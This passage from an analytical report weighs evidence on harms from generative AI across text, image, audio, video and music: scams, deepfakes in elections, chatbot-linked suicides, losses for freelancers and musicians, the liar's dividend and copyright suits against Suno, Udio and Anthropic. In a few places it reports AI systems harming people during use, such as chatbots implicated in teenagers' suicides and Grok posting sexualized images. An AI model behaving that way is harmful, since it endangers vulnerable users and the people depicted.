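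Many of these reports describe scammers who use chatbots to translate messages, invent backgrounds for fake personas or answer victims. But OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them. The comparison is biased in OpenAI's favor, because the company can count only the scammers it recognizes, but it shows that a count of misuse leaves out the harm a model prevents.

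The influence operations that developers caught early on had little effect. In May 2024, OpenAI described five covert campaigns, linked to Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company, that had used its models to write posts and comments. It judged that none had meaningfully increased their audience by doing so. The 2026 review by Bengio and colleagues found that such operations exist but are not yet widespread. Neither finding rules out a successful campaign that used an open-weight model, because no developer would have had logs of it.

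Hacking is a more serious form of misuse. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few. According to Anthropic, the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. An attack on real targets is better evidence of danger than a laboratory test, but this one does not show how many of the break-ins the group could have managed without AI.

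### Harm to people who talk to chatbots

Chatbots can also harm their users without anyone intending it. Several families have sued OpenAI or Character.AI, a company that offers chatbots with invented personalities, after teenagers who had confided in a chatbot died by suicide. These cases are among the most serious recorded for any modality.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or around 1.2 million people a week, had conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many would have had the same thoughts without ChatGPT, and some may have found the conversation helpful, so the figure does not show how many people ChatGPT put at risk. To measure the harm ChatGPT adds, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who do not use it.

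These conversations took place in text because most people type to chatbots. Talking aloud might make a vulnerable user more attached to a chatbot, but it might also help the system detect distress. There are too few recorded cases to show which effect is stronger.

### What happened in elections

Before the many national elections of 2024, experts widely predicted a flood of deepfakes. In a World Economic Forum survey published that January, experts ranked false information as the most severe global risk over the next two years, and the Forum singled out AI as a reason.

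Meta said that AI-generated content made up less than 1% of the misinformation about elections, politics and social issues that its fact-checkers identified during major elections. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections, but no evidence that they changed a result.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 uses of AI in elections and found no intent to deceive in half of them, such as when a campaign used AI to improve its own material. They argued that people could have made most of the deceptive content cheaply without AI. This fits the experiments in which fabricated videos of a scandal were no more credible than fabricated text.

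Developers' precautions may have helped. OpenAI withheld voice cloning partly because 2024 was an election year, and said ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the vote. But people could already download other image models and voice cloners, so these precautions probably don't explain most of the gap between the forecasts and the outcome. A simpler explanation is that political lies were already easy to make, and that it is harder to get people to notice and believe them.

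The reviews have limits. Meta's figure excludes private messages, where a fake recording can spread without reaching a fact-checker, and it is very hard to tell whether one deepfake changed anyone's vote. The results are good evidence against the most alarming forecasts for 2024, but weaker evidence about elections in 2026 and later, because Sora 2 and Veo 3 have since made realistic video with speech widely available.

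### The missing denominator

Marchal and colleagues' totals of 86 for images and 51 for audio measure how much misuse reached the news, so they don't show that image models are more dangerous than voice models. To estimate how likely any one use is to cause harm, we would also need to know how many times people used each kind of model.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose people generated ten billion images during the study. The number of voice clips depends on what we count. It might also be ten billion if we include all synthetic speech, such as audiobooks and customer service messages, but one billion if we include only clips that copy a real person's voice.

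| What counts as use of a voice model | Image misuse per billion images | Audio misuse per billion clips | Which looks riskier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All synthetic speech: 10 billion clips | 8.6 | 5.1 | Images, by about 1.7 times |
| Cloned voices only: 1 billion clips | 8.6 | 51 | Audio, by about 6 times |

Comparing cloned voices with only the 28 cases of audio impersonation would be fairer, since some of the other 23 cases may have used generic voices. That would reduce the rate to 28 per billion, still more than three times the rate for images. This comparison is the relevant one for a developer deciding whether to offer voice cloning, because millions of harmless audiobooks are little evidence of how risky it is to let users copy a stranger's voice.

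Underreporting can reverse the ranking again. If N is the number of reported cases, r is the share of cases that people report, and U is the number of uses, then:

rate of misuse = N ÷ (r × U)

If half of all image misuse becomes public but only one in 50 misused voice clips does, the estimated misuse rates are 17 per billion for images and 255 per billion for audio. The audio rate is that high even when we count all ten billion clips of synthetic speech.

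There are good reasons to expect such a difference. A fake nude stays on a website or a phone, where the victim can save it, a charity can find it and a journalist can describe it. The victim usually knows it is fake. A call in a cloned voice leaves nothing behind unless someone records it, and the victim may be too embarrassed to report being deceived. A scam message is easy to save, but its recipient usually cannot tell whether a model wrote it.

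News coverage adds a further bias. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that the media favour sensational incidents and that attacks without a human audience, such as the use of AI to disguise malicious code, may be missing from their data. An AI impersonation of a president is more likely to make the news than one of someone's grandson, and a picture illustrates a story better than spam text does.

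Outsiders could measure the Grok episode well because Grok posted its images publicly, where anyone could take a random sample and count the share that were sexualized. Nobody outside xAI can do the same for images that users made privately in the app. Any developer that hosts a model could publish such rates by sampling its own outputs, as OpenAI did for conversations involving suicidal thoughts. Comparable figures for images, cloned voices and video would let outsiders compare misuse across these modalities on hosted services, though they would still know little about what people do with open-weight models on their own computers.

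## Effects on creative markets and public trust

Generated content can cause disruption, meaning harm to people's work and to public trust, even when nobody breaks a rule. Records of misuse leave this harm out. If one modality caused much more disruption than the others, developers would have a reason to release it more slowly, even if few people misused it.

### Generated music on streaming services

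Since the beginning of 2025, Deezer has run a detector on the songs it receives, so it has some of the best public figures on generated music. A company announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), reports that by October 2026 Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully generated tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days. Generated tracks had first passed half of daily uploads that July (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés*).

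People rarely listen to these tracks. They account for 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, which found that up to 85% of streams of generated tracks were fraudulent in 2025. At that rate, genuine listening would make up only 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. The true share is probably higher, because 85% is Deezer's highest figure and is a year older than the 1% to 3% estimate. Deezer also keeps the generated tracks it detects out of its recommendations, so they may get more plays on other services.

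Many listeners have some AI-generated music without knowing it. In October, nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services had at least one fully generated track in their libraries. In Deezer's latest survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. But the 57% includes anyone with even one such track, and someone can have a single generated song among 2,000 others without costing human musicians much.

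Streaming fraud takes money from musicians because most services pay them from a shared pool. The service sets aside part of its revenue and divides it according to each artist's share of all streams. Suppose the pool is €1 million and listeners play songs 100 million times, so each stream earns one cent. A fraudster uploads 10,000 AI-generated tracks and has software play each one 200 times. These 2 million extra streams lower the rate to 0.98 cents per stream. The fraudster collects about €19,600, all of it from other people's royalties. A singer with a million genuine streams gets about €9,800 instead of €10,000.

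A streaming service would easily notice a fraudster playing one song 2 million times, but a music generator cheaply supplies enough tracks to spread those plays thinly. Deezer pays no royalties on streams it identifies as fraudulent, so musicians lose money only to the fraudulent streams it misses, and Deezer cannot count those. Deezer also sells its detector to other companies, so it has a financial interest in the figures it reports.

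Generated songs can also reduce musicians' income without fraud. If real people gave generated songs 2 million of their 100 million plays, human musicians would lose 2% of the royalty pool.

Forecasts of musicians' losses are much larger. Wendel cites a study that forecasts nearly 25% of creators' revenue, or as much as €4 billion, will be at risk by 2028. CISAC, an international body for the societies that collect creators' royalties, commissioned the study from the consulting firm PMP Strategy, and Deezer took part. CISAC's members have an interest in a high estimate because they would benefit from new licence fees. Generated music's small share of streams does not refute the forecast, because musicians also earn money from other sources, such as background music for advertisements.

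### Work for writers, artists and translators

Economists have measured what happened to freelancers and artists after an AI generator was released. They compare the change in the amount of work that AI can easily do with the change in the amount it does less well. For example, if writing jobs fell by 25% and manual jobs by 5% over the same months, they would attribute the 20-percentage-point difference to AI. This method removes the effect of a general slump, provided that the two kinds of work would otherwise have followed the same trend.

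*Who is AI replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) applies this method to job posts from a leading freelance platform. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* presents results from a separate study of contracts and earnings on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) compares illustrators with comic artists on Pixiv, a site for anime- and manga-style art, before and after the NovelAI image generator launched in October 2022. Comic artists had less use for the generator because it could not draw a character consistently from one panel to the next.

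In the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026), Samuel Goldberg of Stanford presented a study of a stock-image marketplace. The marketplace announced in December 2022 that it would sell generated images in some markets but not in others, so the researchers could compare the two groups of markets.

| Work | Estimated change after AI arrived | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing and coding jobs | 21% fewer job posts | Demirci and colleagues |
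| Image-creation jobs | 17% fewer job posts | Demirci and colleagues |
| Text freelancing, such as copyediting | 2% fewer contracts, 5% lower earnings | Brookings |
| Image freelancing, such as graphic design | About the same as for text | Brookings |
| Illustrations on Pixiv | 10.1% fewer uploads by established illustrators | Kim and colleagues |
| Human-made stock images | 28% fewer sales, 29% fewer active artists | Ryan Institute |

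Text and image generators had similar effects in both studies that measured the two, which gives developers little reason to be more cautious about one than the other. The studies' estimates of the size of the effect differ, partly because one measured job posts and the other measured contracts. Posts can fall sharply without a similar fall in contracts, since many posts never lead to a hire. The Upwork study also covered only six to eight months after each release, and the losses were still growing when it ended.

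Effects differ greatly between kinds of written work. Posts for freelance writing fell by about 30%, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, found that freelance translators lost work and earnings after ChatGPT's release, while web developers gained both. Developers' earnings could have risen even as coding posts fell, since Demirci and colleagues found that the remaining jobs were more complex and better paid.

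Qiao and colleagues explain the contrast between translators and developers with a model of competition. AI lowers a freelancer's costs, but it also shrinks the market for human work. At first the savings matter more, so every improvement in AI helps the freelancer. Once AI passes a certain level of ability, which differs between occupations, every further improvement hurts. Their preprint, *AI and Jobs* (2023), checked this idea against eleven more freelance markets and the release of GPT-4. Some markets went from gains to losses, and none went the other way. If the pattern holds, results from 2022 and 2023 probably understate the harm today's models do to some occupations, and early gains for workers may not last.

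The stock-image study shows that buyers can gain while artists lose. Total sales rose by 82%. For every 100 images the marketplace would otherwise have sold, it sold about 72 human-made images and 110 generated ones. Most sales of generated images were additional, but human artists lost more than a quarter of their sales. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, conclude that buyers treat generated images as substitutes for human-made ones. Average quality also rose by 10%, and Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, describes the outcome as a gain for consumers.

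On Pixiv, fewer than 0.5% of established creators switched to making mostly generated images. Newcomers made most of the generated illustrations, and those who relied on AI posted about 15 a month, compared with 1.6 for established illustrators. Human illustrators also received fewer bookmarks, which matter because artists turn attention into paid subscriptions. Commercial illustrators' uploads fell by 14.3% relative to those of commercial comic artists. Some of that gap may reflect extra work by the commercial comic artists, who posted about 12% more than other comic artists after the launch. Uploads are also an imperfect guide to income.

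Translators faced competition from machines long before ChatGPT. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010 and found lower translator employment where people used Google Translate more. Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025) puts the total at about 28,000 fewer posts. Language models added to a decline that had already begun, so they account for only part of the loss.

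Some translators now correct machine-translated drafts. This service costs clients about 40% less than ordinary translation, and they order more of it, according to Slow Boring's *How human translators are coping*. If a translator's pay per word fell by the same 40%, they would have to handle two-thirds more words an hour to earn as much as before.

Freelancers in other fields also use tools that clients can use instead of hiring them. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, calls this position "the adoption bind".

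Survey results are bleaker than those of most of the market studies. In January 2024, Britain's Society of Authors surveyed its members and other authors about AI. More than a third of the translators who replied had lost work to it, and more than 40% said their income had fallen in value, according to *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026). Among illustrators, 26% had lost work and 37% reported lower income, according to *The silent collapse*, by CEPIC, a trade body for picture agencies. Respondents know their own clients, but those who had lost work may have been more likely to answer, and the survey had no comparison group.

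National statistics show little damage so far. According to Winsome Marketing's *Generative AI Hasn't Hurt Artists' Earnings — Yet*, Christos Makridis compared the pay of American artists in occupations with high and low exposure to AI from 2017 to 2024 and found no clear difference. But average pay can hide losses if the worst-paid artists leave the profession. In *Creative work in the age of generative AI*, Makridis suggests that AI is already reorganizing creative work and may lengthen working hours before pay adjusts.

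*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites similar results outside the arts, including a Danish study in which AI was not the main cause of falling employment among young workers. It also warns that economic shocks can reduce work in AI-exposed occupations at the same time as AI does. These national results are consistent with the losses on freelance platforms, because clients can stop hiring freelancers at once, while employers adjust more slowly.

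Evidence is thinnest for voice actors and musicians, because the freelance and marketplace studies mostly cover writing, coding, translation and pictures. Makridis's study rated composers and music directors as highly exposed to AI, but its result for artists as a group does not show what happened to composers. A session singer or audiobook narrator may have lost a lot of work without appearing in any of these figures. Developers have been especially cautious about voice and music, but they can't yet point to larger measured income losses there than in writing or illustration.

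### When people dismiss real evidence as fake

Generators can also help people who never use them, because a politician caught on a genuine recording can call it a deepfake. This excuse is more plausible when people know that convincing fakes exist. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the *liar's dividend*. In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump falsely claimed that AI had created the crowd in a photograph of Kamala Harris's arrival in Detroit.

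In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the effect of politicians dismissing real scandals as misinformation, using five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real political scandal from a written report or a video. Some then read an invented statement in which the politician dismissed the story, either by stressing how hard it is to know what is true or by blaming opponents.

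Both types raised support for the politician, and they worked better than apologizing or staying silent. They worked against written reports but had little effect against video, apparently because viewers could see the event for themselves instead of having to trust a report. This fits Wittenberg and colleagues' finding that people are surer an event happened when they watch it than when they read about it.

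Schiff and colleagues found that the liar's dividend, the benefit politicians get from falsely calling real evidence fake, was largest for text, which complicates the case for being most cautious about video. Politicians could dismiss written reports as "fake news" long before language models existed. But the experiments took place before the public could use Sora or Veo 3. If people get used to realistic generated video, genuine footage may no longer protect the public against false denials, and video would then lose more of its value as evidence than text would. Repeating the experiments now would show whether this has begun.

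Distrust can also grow without any politician encouraging it. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found that warnings about deepfakes did not help people spot them, but made people more likely to think that real political videos were fake. A developer that publicizes the dangers of a video model may therefore cause some of the distrust it wants to prevent.

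People can lose trust in news and still turn more to reliable sources. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante et al., 2025) describes an experiment with readers of the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. A randomly chosen group saw how hard it is to tell generated images from real ones. Their trust in news, including the newspaper itself, fell by 0.1 standard deviations. Yet they visited the newspaper's website 2.5% more often and were slightly more likely to keep their subscriptions over the next five months. They may have concluded that a source with a reputation to protect was worth more. People who had never trusted a newspaper might react differently.

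Surveys also show that people can use AI more without trusting it more. In Deezer's latest survey, 84% of respondents had used AI at least a few times, up 12 percentage points in a year, but only 17% said they trusted it. But the survey measures distrust of AI, and people can distrust a chatbot while still believing a photograph in the news.

### What withholding one model could change

How much work creative workers lose and how much trust the public loses depend on the combined output of all generators, so one developer's restraint may make little difference, as when Google withheld Imagen.

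Pixiv shows that a single release can still matter. DALL-E and Midjourney were available before NovelAI, but the share of AI-generated posts rose much more steeply after NovelAI's launch. By July 2025, about 360,000 posts had a NovelAI tag, compared with fewer than 12,000 for each of the other two. NovelAI was much better at the style that Pixiv's users wanted. However, it relied on Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download, so another company could probably have built something similar. Withholding NovelAI would most likely have only delayed the illustrators' losses.

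Marketplaces can limit the damage even after a model is public. The stock-image company could not control who released image generators, but it decided which of its markets would accept their output. Deezer keeps generated songs in its catalogue but does not recommend them. Such rules apply to the output of many models at once, which no single developer's decision can do.

Withholding a model does even less to reduce the liar's dividend, the advantage a politician gains from being able to dismiss real evidence as fake. The politician only needs the public to know that convincing fakes are possible, and a developer can spread that knowledge by publishing a few impressive samples, even if nobody else has access to the model.

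Supporters of early delay can reply that postponing a loss is worthwhile if others use the time to prepare. Musicians could negotiate licences before generated songs compete with theirs, instead of relying on copyright suits afterwards. Streaming services could prepare labels and detectors. Deezer says it can extend its detector to almost any music generator if it has examples of the output, so a developer could give streaming services a head start by supplying examples before public release, much as OpenAI did for defenders against hacking.

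Without such preparation, protections tend to arrive late. Deezer began labelling AI-generated music in June 2025 but did not plan to let users filter it out of searches until December 2026. The filter will not cover songs made with some help from AI, which remain harder to detect, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter* (2026).

Labels also have drawbacks. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024) that labeling a headline as AI-generated made readers doubt it even when it was true or a person had written it. Delaying a release also deprives buyers of cheaper work and a wider choice.

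Delay is more useful in some markets than in others. Labels and detectors help creators whose audiences would choose human work if they could recognize it. In Deezer's survey, 41% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully generated music, so many musicians might benefit. But labels don't help a translator whose client knowingly chose machine translation because it was cheaper.

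## Legal exposure and how far release decisions follow it

Record companies are much better placed to sue over AI than most writers or illustrators, and a lawsuit can change what a developer offers before anyone has measured the harm. If release decisions follow legal exposure, we would expect developers to be strictest where lawsuits are most likely, and to change their policies when a lawsuit or settlement changes the risk.

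### What a developer risks in each modality

In the United States, a copyright owner who registered in time can claim *statutory damages* without proving a loss. A court can award from $750 to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. A developer's potential bill therefore depends heavily on how many works are owned by the copyright owners suing it.

Music carries high legal exposure because three companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, control much of the world's commercially recorded music. In June 2024, their labels sued the music generator Suno over 560 recordings, which could cost it $84 million at the maximum damages rate. Universal and Sony later gained access to Suno's training data and, in September 2026, filed a second suit over 60,202 more recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). If Suno loses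 and each recording counts separately, damages in the second suit would range from $45 million to about $9 billion.

A song usually has two copyrights, one in the recording and one in the composition and lyrics, so music publishers and collecting societies, which gather royalties for songwriters, can also sue over it. Painters and photographers own copyrights too, but few of them have thousands of registered works or could pay for years of litigation. In film, as in music, ownership is concentrated. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) shows 138 suits as of August 29, including Disney's cases against Midjourney and MiniMax, which offer image and video generators.

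| Modality | Most likely opponents | Typical claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text | Authors, newspapers, music publishers; families of injured users | Copying books, articles and lyrics; libel; dangerous advice |
| Still image | Artists, photo agencies, film studios; people in fake images; regulators | Copying pictures and characters; intimate imagery |
| Video | Film studios; actors and estates; regulators | Copying films and characters; use of likenesses; intimate imagery |
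| Speech | Actors, singers and voice actors | Imitating a voice; collecting voiceprints |
| Music | Record companies, publishers, collecting societies, singers | Copying recordings, compositions and lyrics; imitating a voice |
| Other sound | Owners of recorded effects | Copying recordings |

Developers' main defence in the United States is *fair use*, which permits some copying without a licence. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the developer copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Courts found fair use when Anthropic and Meta trained language models on books (Contreras, 2026), though the judge in Meta's case thought such training would usually be unlawful. In September 2026, an appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used Westlaw's summaries of court decisions to train a rival legal search tool, but the court distinguished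 that tool from generative AI.

According to Morrison Foerster's *AI trends for 2026 copyright litigation* (2026), judges increasingly agree that training a general-purpose model is "highly transformative", meaning that it uses copyrighted works for a very different purpose. This favours chatbot developers. Developers of music generators have a weaker argument, because their models make only music, and the output can compete with the songs they were trained on.

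Copyright protects a recording of someone speaking but not the voice itself, so a person whose voice a model imitates usually has to rely on other laws. In 1988, a federal appeals court allowed the singer Bette Midler to sue Ford, whose advertising agency had hired another singer to imitate her after she turned down a commercial. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects everyone's voice, including simulations of it. It also allows claims against a company that offers a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a person's voice or likeness without permission, which puts a dedicated voice cloner at greater legal risk than a general assistant that can speak. A record company can sue on behalf of an artist it has under exclusive contract, so concentrated ownership in the music industry matters for singers' voices as well. The NO FAKES Act, proposed in Congress, would create a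 similar right nationwide.

The Take It Down Act, which became US law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish non-consensual intimate imagery, including AI-generated fakes. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. These duties fall on people who publish the images and platforms that host them, so a company that only supplies an image model faces little direct risk under the act. A company whose model posts its pictures on a social network faces more risk.

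The EU's AI Act treats text differently from other modalities. Under Article 50, which began to apply in August 2026, providers must mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake image, recording or video must tell people it is artificial, with a lighter rule for obvious art and satire. For text, the duty to tell people covers only writing meant to inform the public about matters of public interest, and it does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

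Article 50 gives developers little reason to withhold a model, because the labels it requires are easy to add. The EU's ban on undressing tools, which took effect in December 2026, is stricter. It covers systems designed for undressing, as well as general image generators whose providers have not taken reasonable measures to prevent that use. Developers of open-weight image models may find this hard to satisfy, since users can delete a filter.

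### Licensed music and scraped pictures at Stability AI

Stability AI is a useful test because it treated images and music differently in 2022. It released Stable Diffusion, which was trained on scraped images, while Harmonai, the music group it backed, trained only on music it was free to use. Both used diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into an image or a sound, so the technology does not explain the difference.

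Some of the best evidence that release decisions follow legal exposure comes from Stability AI, which was more careful with music than with its image model. Harmonai named legal trouble as a reason. If Stability AI had been responding to harm, it should have been more careful with the image model, which people could use to make fake nudes.

The two projects differed in other ways, however. A public collection of links to pictures already existed, but none existed for hit songs. Harmonai worked closely with musicians, and some people working on audio at Stability AI clearly cared about more than lawsuits. Ed Newton-Rex, who led the audio team, had built a music product on licensed recordings. He resigned in November 2023 because the company was arguing that training on copyrighted work without permission was fair use.

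The careful approach to music was common at the time. By January 2023, the research group Water & Music had interviewed seven music AI companies, including Harmonai, and none had released a model trained on large amounts of unlicensed music. According to Water & Music's *Why music AI companies are not flirting with copyright infringement*, the companies gave three reasons: they wanted to be able to defend themselves in court, many of their founders were musicians who did not want to take from other musicians, and training data that nobody else had would set their products apart. Several considered models such as OpenAI's Jukebox too risky to build into a product.

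Companies rarely admit to a legal motive, so these interviews are unusually direct evidence of one. The motive was also strong enough to justify creating original training data, which some companies said could cost millions of dollars. But the interviews cannot show how much each reason mattered, and a company can easily have all three.

Suno's growth contradicted Water & Music's earlier claim that starting with unlicensed music was "essentially a death knell for a music startup". Suno released a test version of its music generator in July 2023, after training on what it later described as tens of millions of recordings. By the time a German court ruled against the company three years later, it had more than a million paying subscribers.

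Suno took the legal risk of launching in the same year that Google held back MusicLM. Legal exposure can explain both decisions, but only if we consider the company's size as well as the modality. A start-up can lose no more than it is worth, while Google could lose several billion dollars in a lawsuit.

### Suno and Udio after the lawsuits

Suno and Udio launched without the record companies' permission and changed their products later, as part of settlements.

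When Udio settled with Universal in October 2025, it immediately stopped users from downloading their songs, although the songs were no more dangerous than before. After users complained, it reopened downloads for 48 hours. Udio also settled with Warner, which left Sony as the only major label without a deal. Sony sued Udio again in July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio*).

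Suno made a larger change. Warner Music Group (2025) announced in November that it had settled its suit against Suno, which would replace its existing models with licensed ones in 2026. Suno also agreed to stop downloads of songs made on free accounts and to cap paying users' monthly downloads.

On September 9, 2026, Suno launched a group of models called v6. In *Introducing v6*, its chief executive, Shulman (2026), said the company would retire all its previous models as v6 became available. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026) reports that Suno trained v6 from scratch on different data, without music from Universal or Sony.

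Suno promised to retire its old models in the agreement that ended a lawsuit, more than nine months before it retired them. AI companies often retire old models when they have better ones, so the retirement alone would prove little, but the promise is hard to explain without the legal dispute.

The settlement changed where Suno's training music came from more than it limited what its models could do. With v6, users can change one word of a finished song, combine several recordings, or turn a photograph into music. If Suno had been trying to prevent deception, it would have had reason to restrict some of these functions. Suno did add checks for unauthorized recordings and lyrics in users' uploads, but these checks mostly protect the owners of that material.

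The download limits may make streaming fraud harder. They also let Suno sell extra downloads to paying users. Songs made on Suno can now qualify for distribution through its partner Believe (Constantin, 2026, *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*). Suno would not have made such a deal if it were trying to keep generated songs off streaming services.

In a new lawsuit, Universal and Sony argue that Suno's v6 model still depends on their music because the company found a roundabout way to train it on unlicensed songs, according to Campbell (2026), in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*. Suno acknowledges using data about which of two generated songs a user preferred, but says this does not include audio that users uploaded. If users were choosing between songs generated by older models, v6 may have learned something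 from those songs. No court has yet decided whether that would count as copying.

The main American case against Suno is still some way from a decision. Suno admits in PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) that it used a downloading tool to take training audio from YouTube, but it pleads fair use. On October 30, Suno asked the court to pause the second suit until the judge rules in the first on whether its training was fair use. The deadline for motions that could decide the first suit is June 22, 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). Developers of music generators will therefore have to make many release decisions before the court rules on fair use.

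### The Munich ruling on memorized songs

A German court has ruled against Suno in a case brought by the collecting society GEMA. The case concerned six songs, including "Forever Young" and "Rasputin", that were in the training data for versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's music generator. GEMA's staff entered each song's title, lyrics and a musical style, but did not describe the melody, harmony or rhythm. They repeated the same prompt until Suno produced music that resembled the original, which took four attempts for one song and 176 for another.

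On July 31, 2026, the Munich Regional Court decided that the resemblances between Suno's output and existing songs were too long and complex to be coincidences, so Suno's model must have memorized the songs. It held that storing a song in a model's weights counts as copying if someone can get the song back out, even though the weights contain no recognizable audio file. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, a European exception for text and data mining did not help Suno. The exception lets developers copy works to find patterns in them, but the court held that it does not let them keep the works. Suno also lacked lawful access to the recordings because it had bypassed YouTube's protection against downloading.

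The court ordered Suno to stop offering the model in Germany, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation (PPC Land, *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*). Suno said it was considering an appeal and that the court had misunderstood its technology and American law (Green, 2026, *Humans 1, AI 0*).

The 176 attempts are the most debatable part of the evidence. The court noted that Suno's app had 2.21 million visitors in one month, so even one close copy in every 176 prompts would affect the market. But most visitors do not paste in the full lyrics of a famous song, which themselves suggest a rhythm. GEMA's tests are good evidence that the model had memorized some songs, but they do not show how often ordinary users get copies.

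Because Suno's training took place in the United States, the court also considered whether it was fair use under American law, and decided it was not. It distinguished the rulings in favour of Anthropic and Meta because those cases did not involve outputs that closely resembled the training material. American judges do not have to follow the Munich court, but its reasoning gives developers a reason to test for memorization before they release a model.

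European courts have ruled differently on different modalities. In November 2025, the High Court in London found that Stable Diffusion does not store copies of its training images. That same month, a Munich court held that ChatGPT had infringed copyright by memorizing and reproducing nine German song lyrics, according to Thyagarajan's *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright*. The case was still under appeal in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). After the ChatGPT ruling, the same Munich chamber also ruled against Suno, a music model, and GEMA brought both cases. A developer's legal exposure may depend more on who owns the training material than on what the model produces.

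### Anthropic's lyrics and books

Music publishers have also sued Anthropic, which does not sell a music generator. Universal, Concord and ABKCO accused it in 2023 of training Claude on lyrics without permission. In March 2025, Judge Eumi Lee refused to block that training while the case continued, finding that the publishers had not shown irreparable harm (Claims Journal, 2025). Anthropic had already agreed to keep filters that stop Claude from reproducing the publishers' lyrics.

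The publishers have asked Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed copyright in the lyrics to 499 songs, in training and in Claude's answers. Anthropic argues that its training was fair use and that users are responsible for any lyrics Claude produces, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). The Munich court had rejected a similar argument about users' responsibility from OpenAI and Suno.

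Lee heard both sides in October 2026 and gave mixed signals. On October 21, she seemed open to finding that lyrics mixing several songs could be fair use (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). Nine days later, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which outputs were at issue (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). She had not ruled by the end of that hearing. In early November, a judge dismissed another suit against Anthropic over more than 20,000 songs but allowed the publishers to file a revised complaint (Law360, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

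Anthropic's largest copyright payment was over books. In September 2025, it agreed to a settlement paying authors and publishers at least $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books, and a court gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files it had downloaded, but not to withdraw or retrain any model.

Suno had to retire all its models, while Anthropic paid a large sum and kept its own. The two companies were settling different claims. Suno had no ruling that its training was fair use, whereas the judge in the book case had already ruled that training on books was, so the remaining dispute was about how Anthropic had obtained them.

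The concentrated ownership of music rights probably mattered too. It makes a music developer easier to sue, but it also makes a licensed replacement easier to build. Warner, BMG and Believe could license enough music to Suno for a new generator. With books, a cash payment was much simpler, because Anthropic would have had to negotiate licenses with an enormous number of writers. Anthropic also told the court that building Claude had required essentially all publicly available text on the web, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026).

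### OpenAI's reversals on characters and a voice

When OpenAI launched Sora 2 in September 2025, it blocked videos of living public figures but let users generate many copyrighted characters unless the owners objected. Three days later, after videos of those characters had spread widely, chief executive Sam Altman said the company would give owners more control, under a system closer to asking their permission first.

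In December, Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for use in Sora. Videos of those characters had been a legal problem and became a selling point, although they would have looked much the same to viewers. Legal exposure explains this change much better than harm does, because a video of a cartoon character rarely defrauds anyone. OpenAI discontinued Sora before there was much evidence of how the arrangement would work.

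Legal exposure explains OpenAI's original rules less well. A company worried mainly about lawsuits would have restricted Disney's characters before launch, as OpenAI did with public figures. OpenAI seems to have been willing to risk a copyright dispute to make its app popular, but less willing to risk an outcry over fake videos of real people.

The withdrawal of the Sky voice in May 2024 is harder to interpret. Scarlett Johansson had declined OpenAI's request the previous year to provide a voice for ChatGPT. After OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o with Sky, her lawyers sent two letters asking how the company had created the voice, and OpenAI then paused it. Sky had been available for eight months, and the risk of it deceiving someone had not increased.

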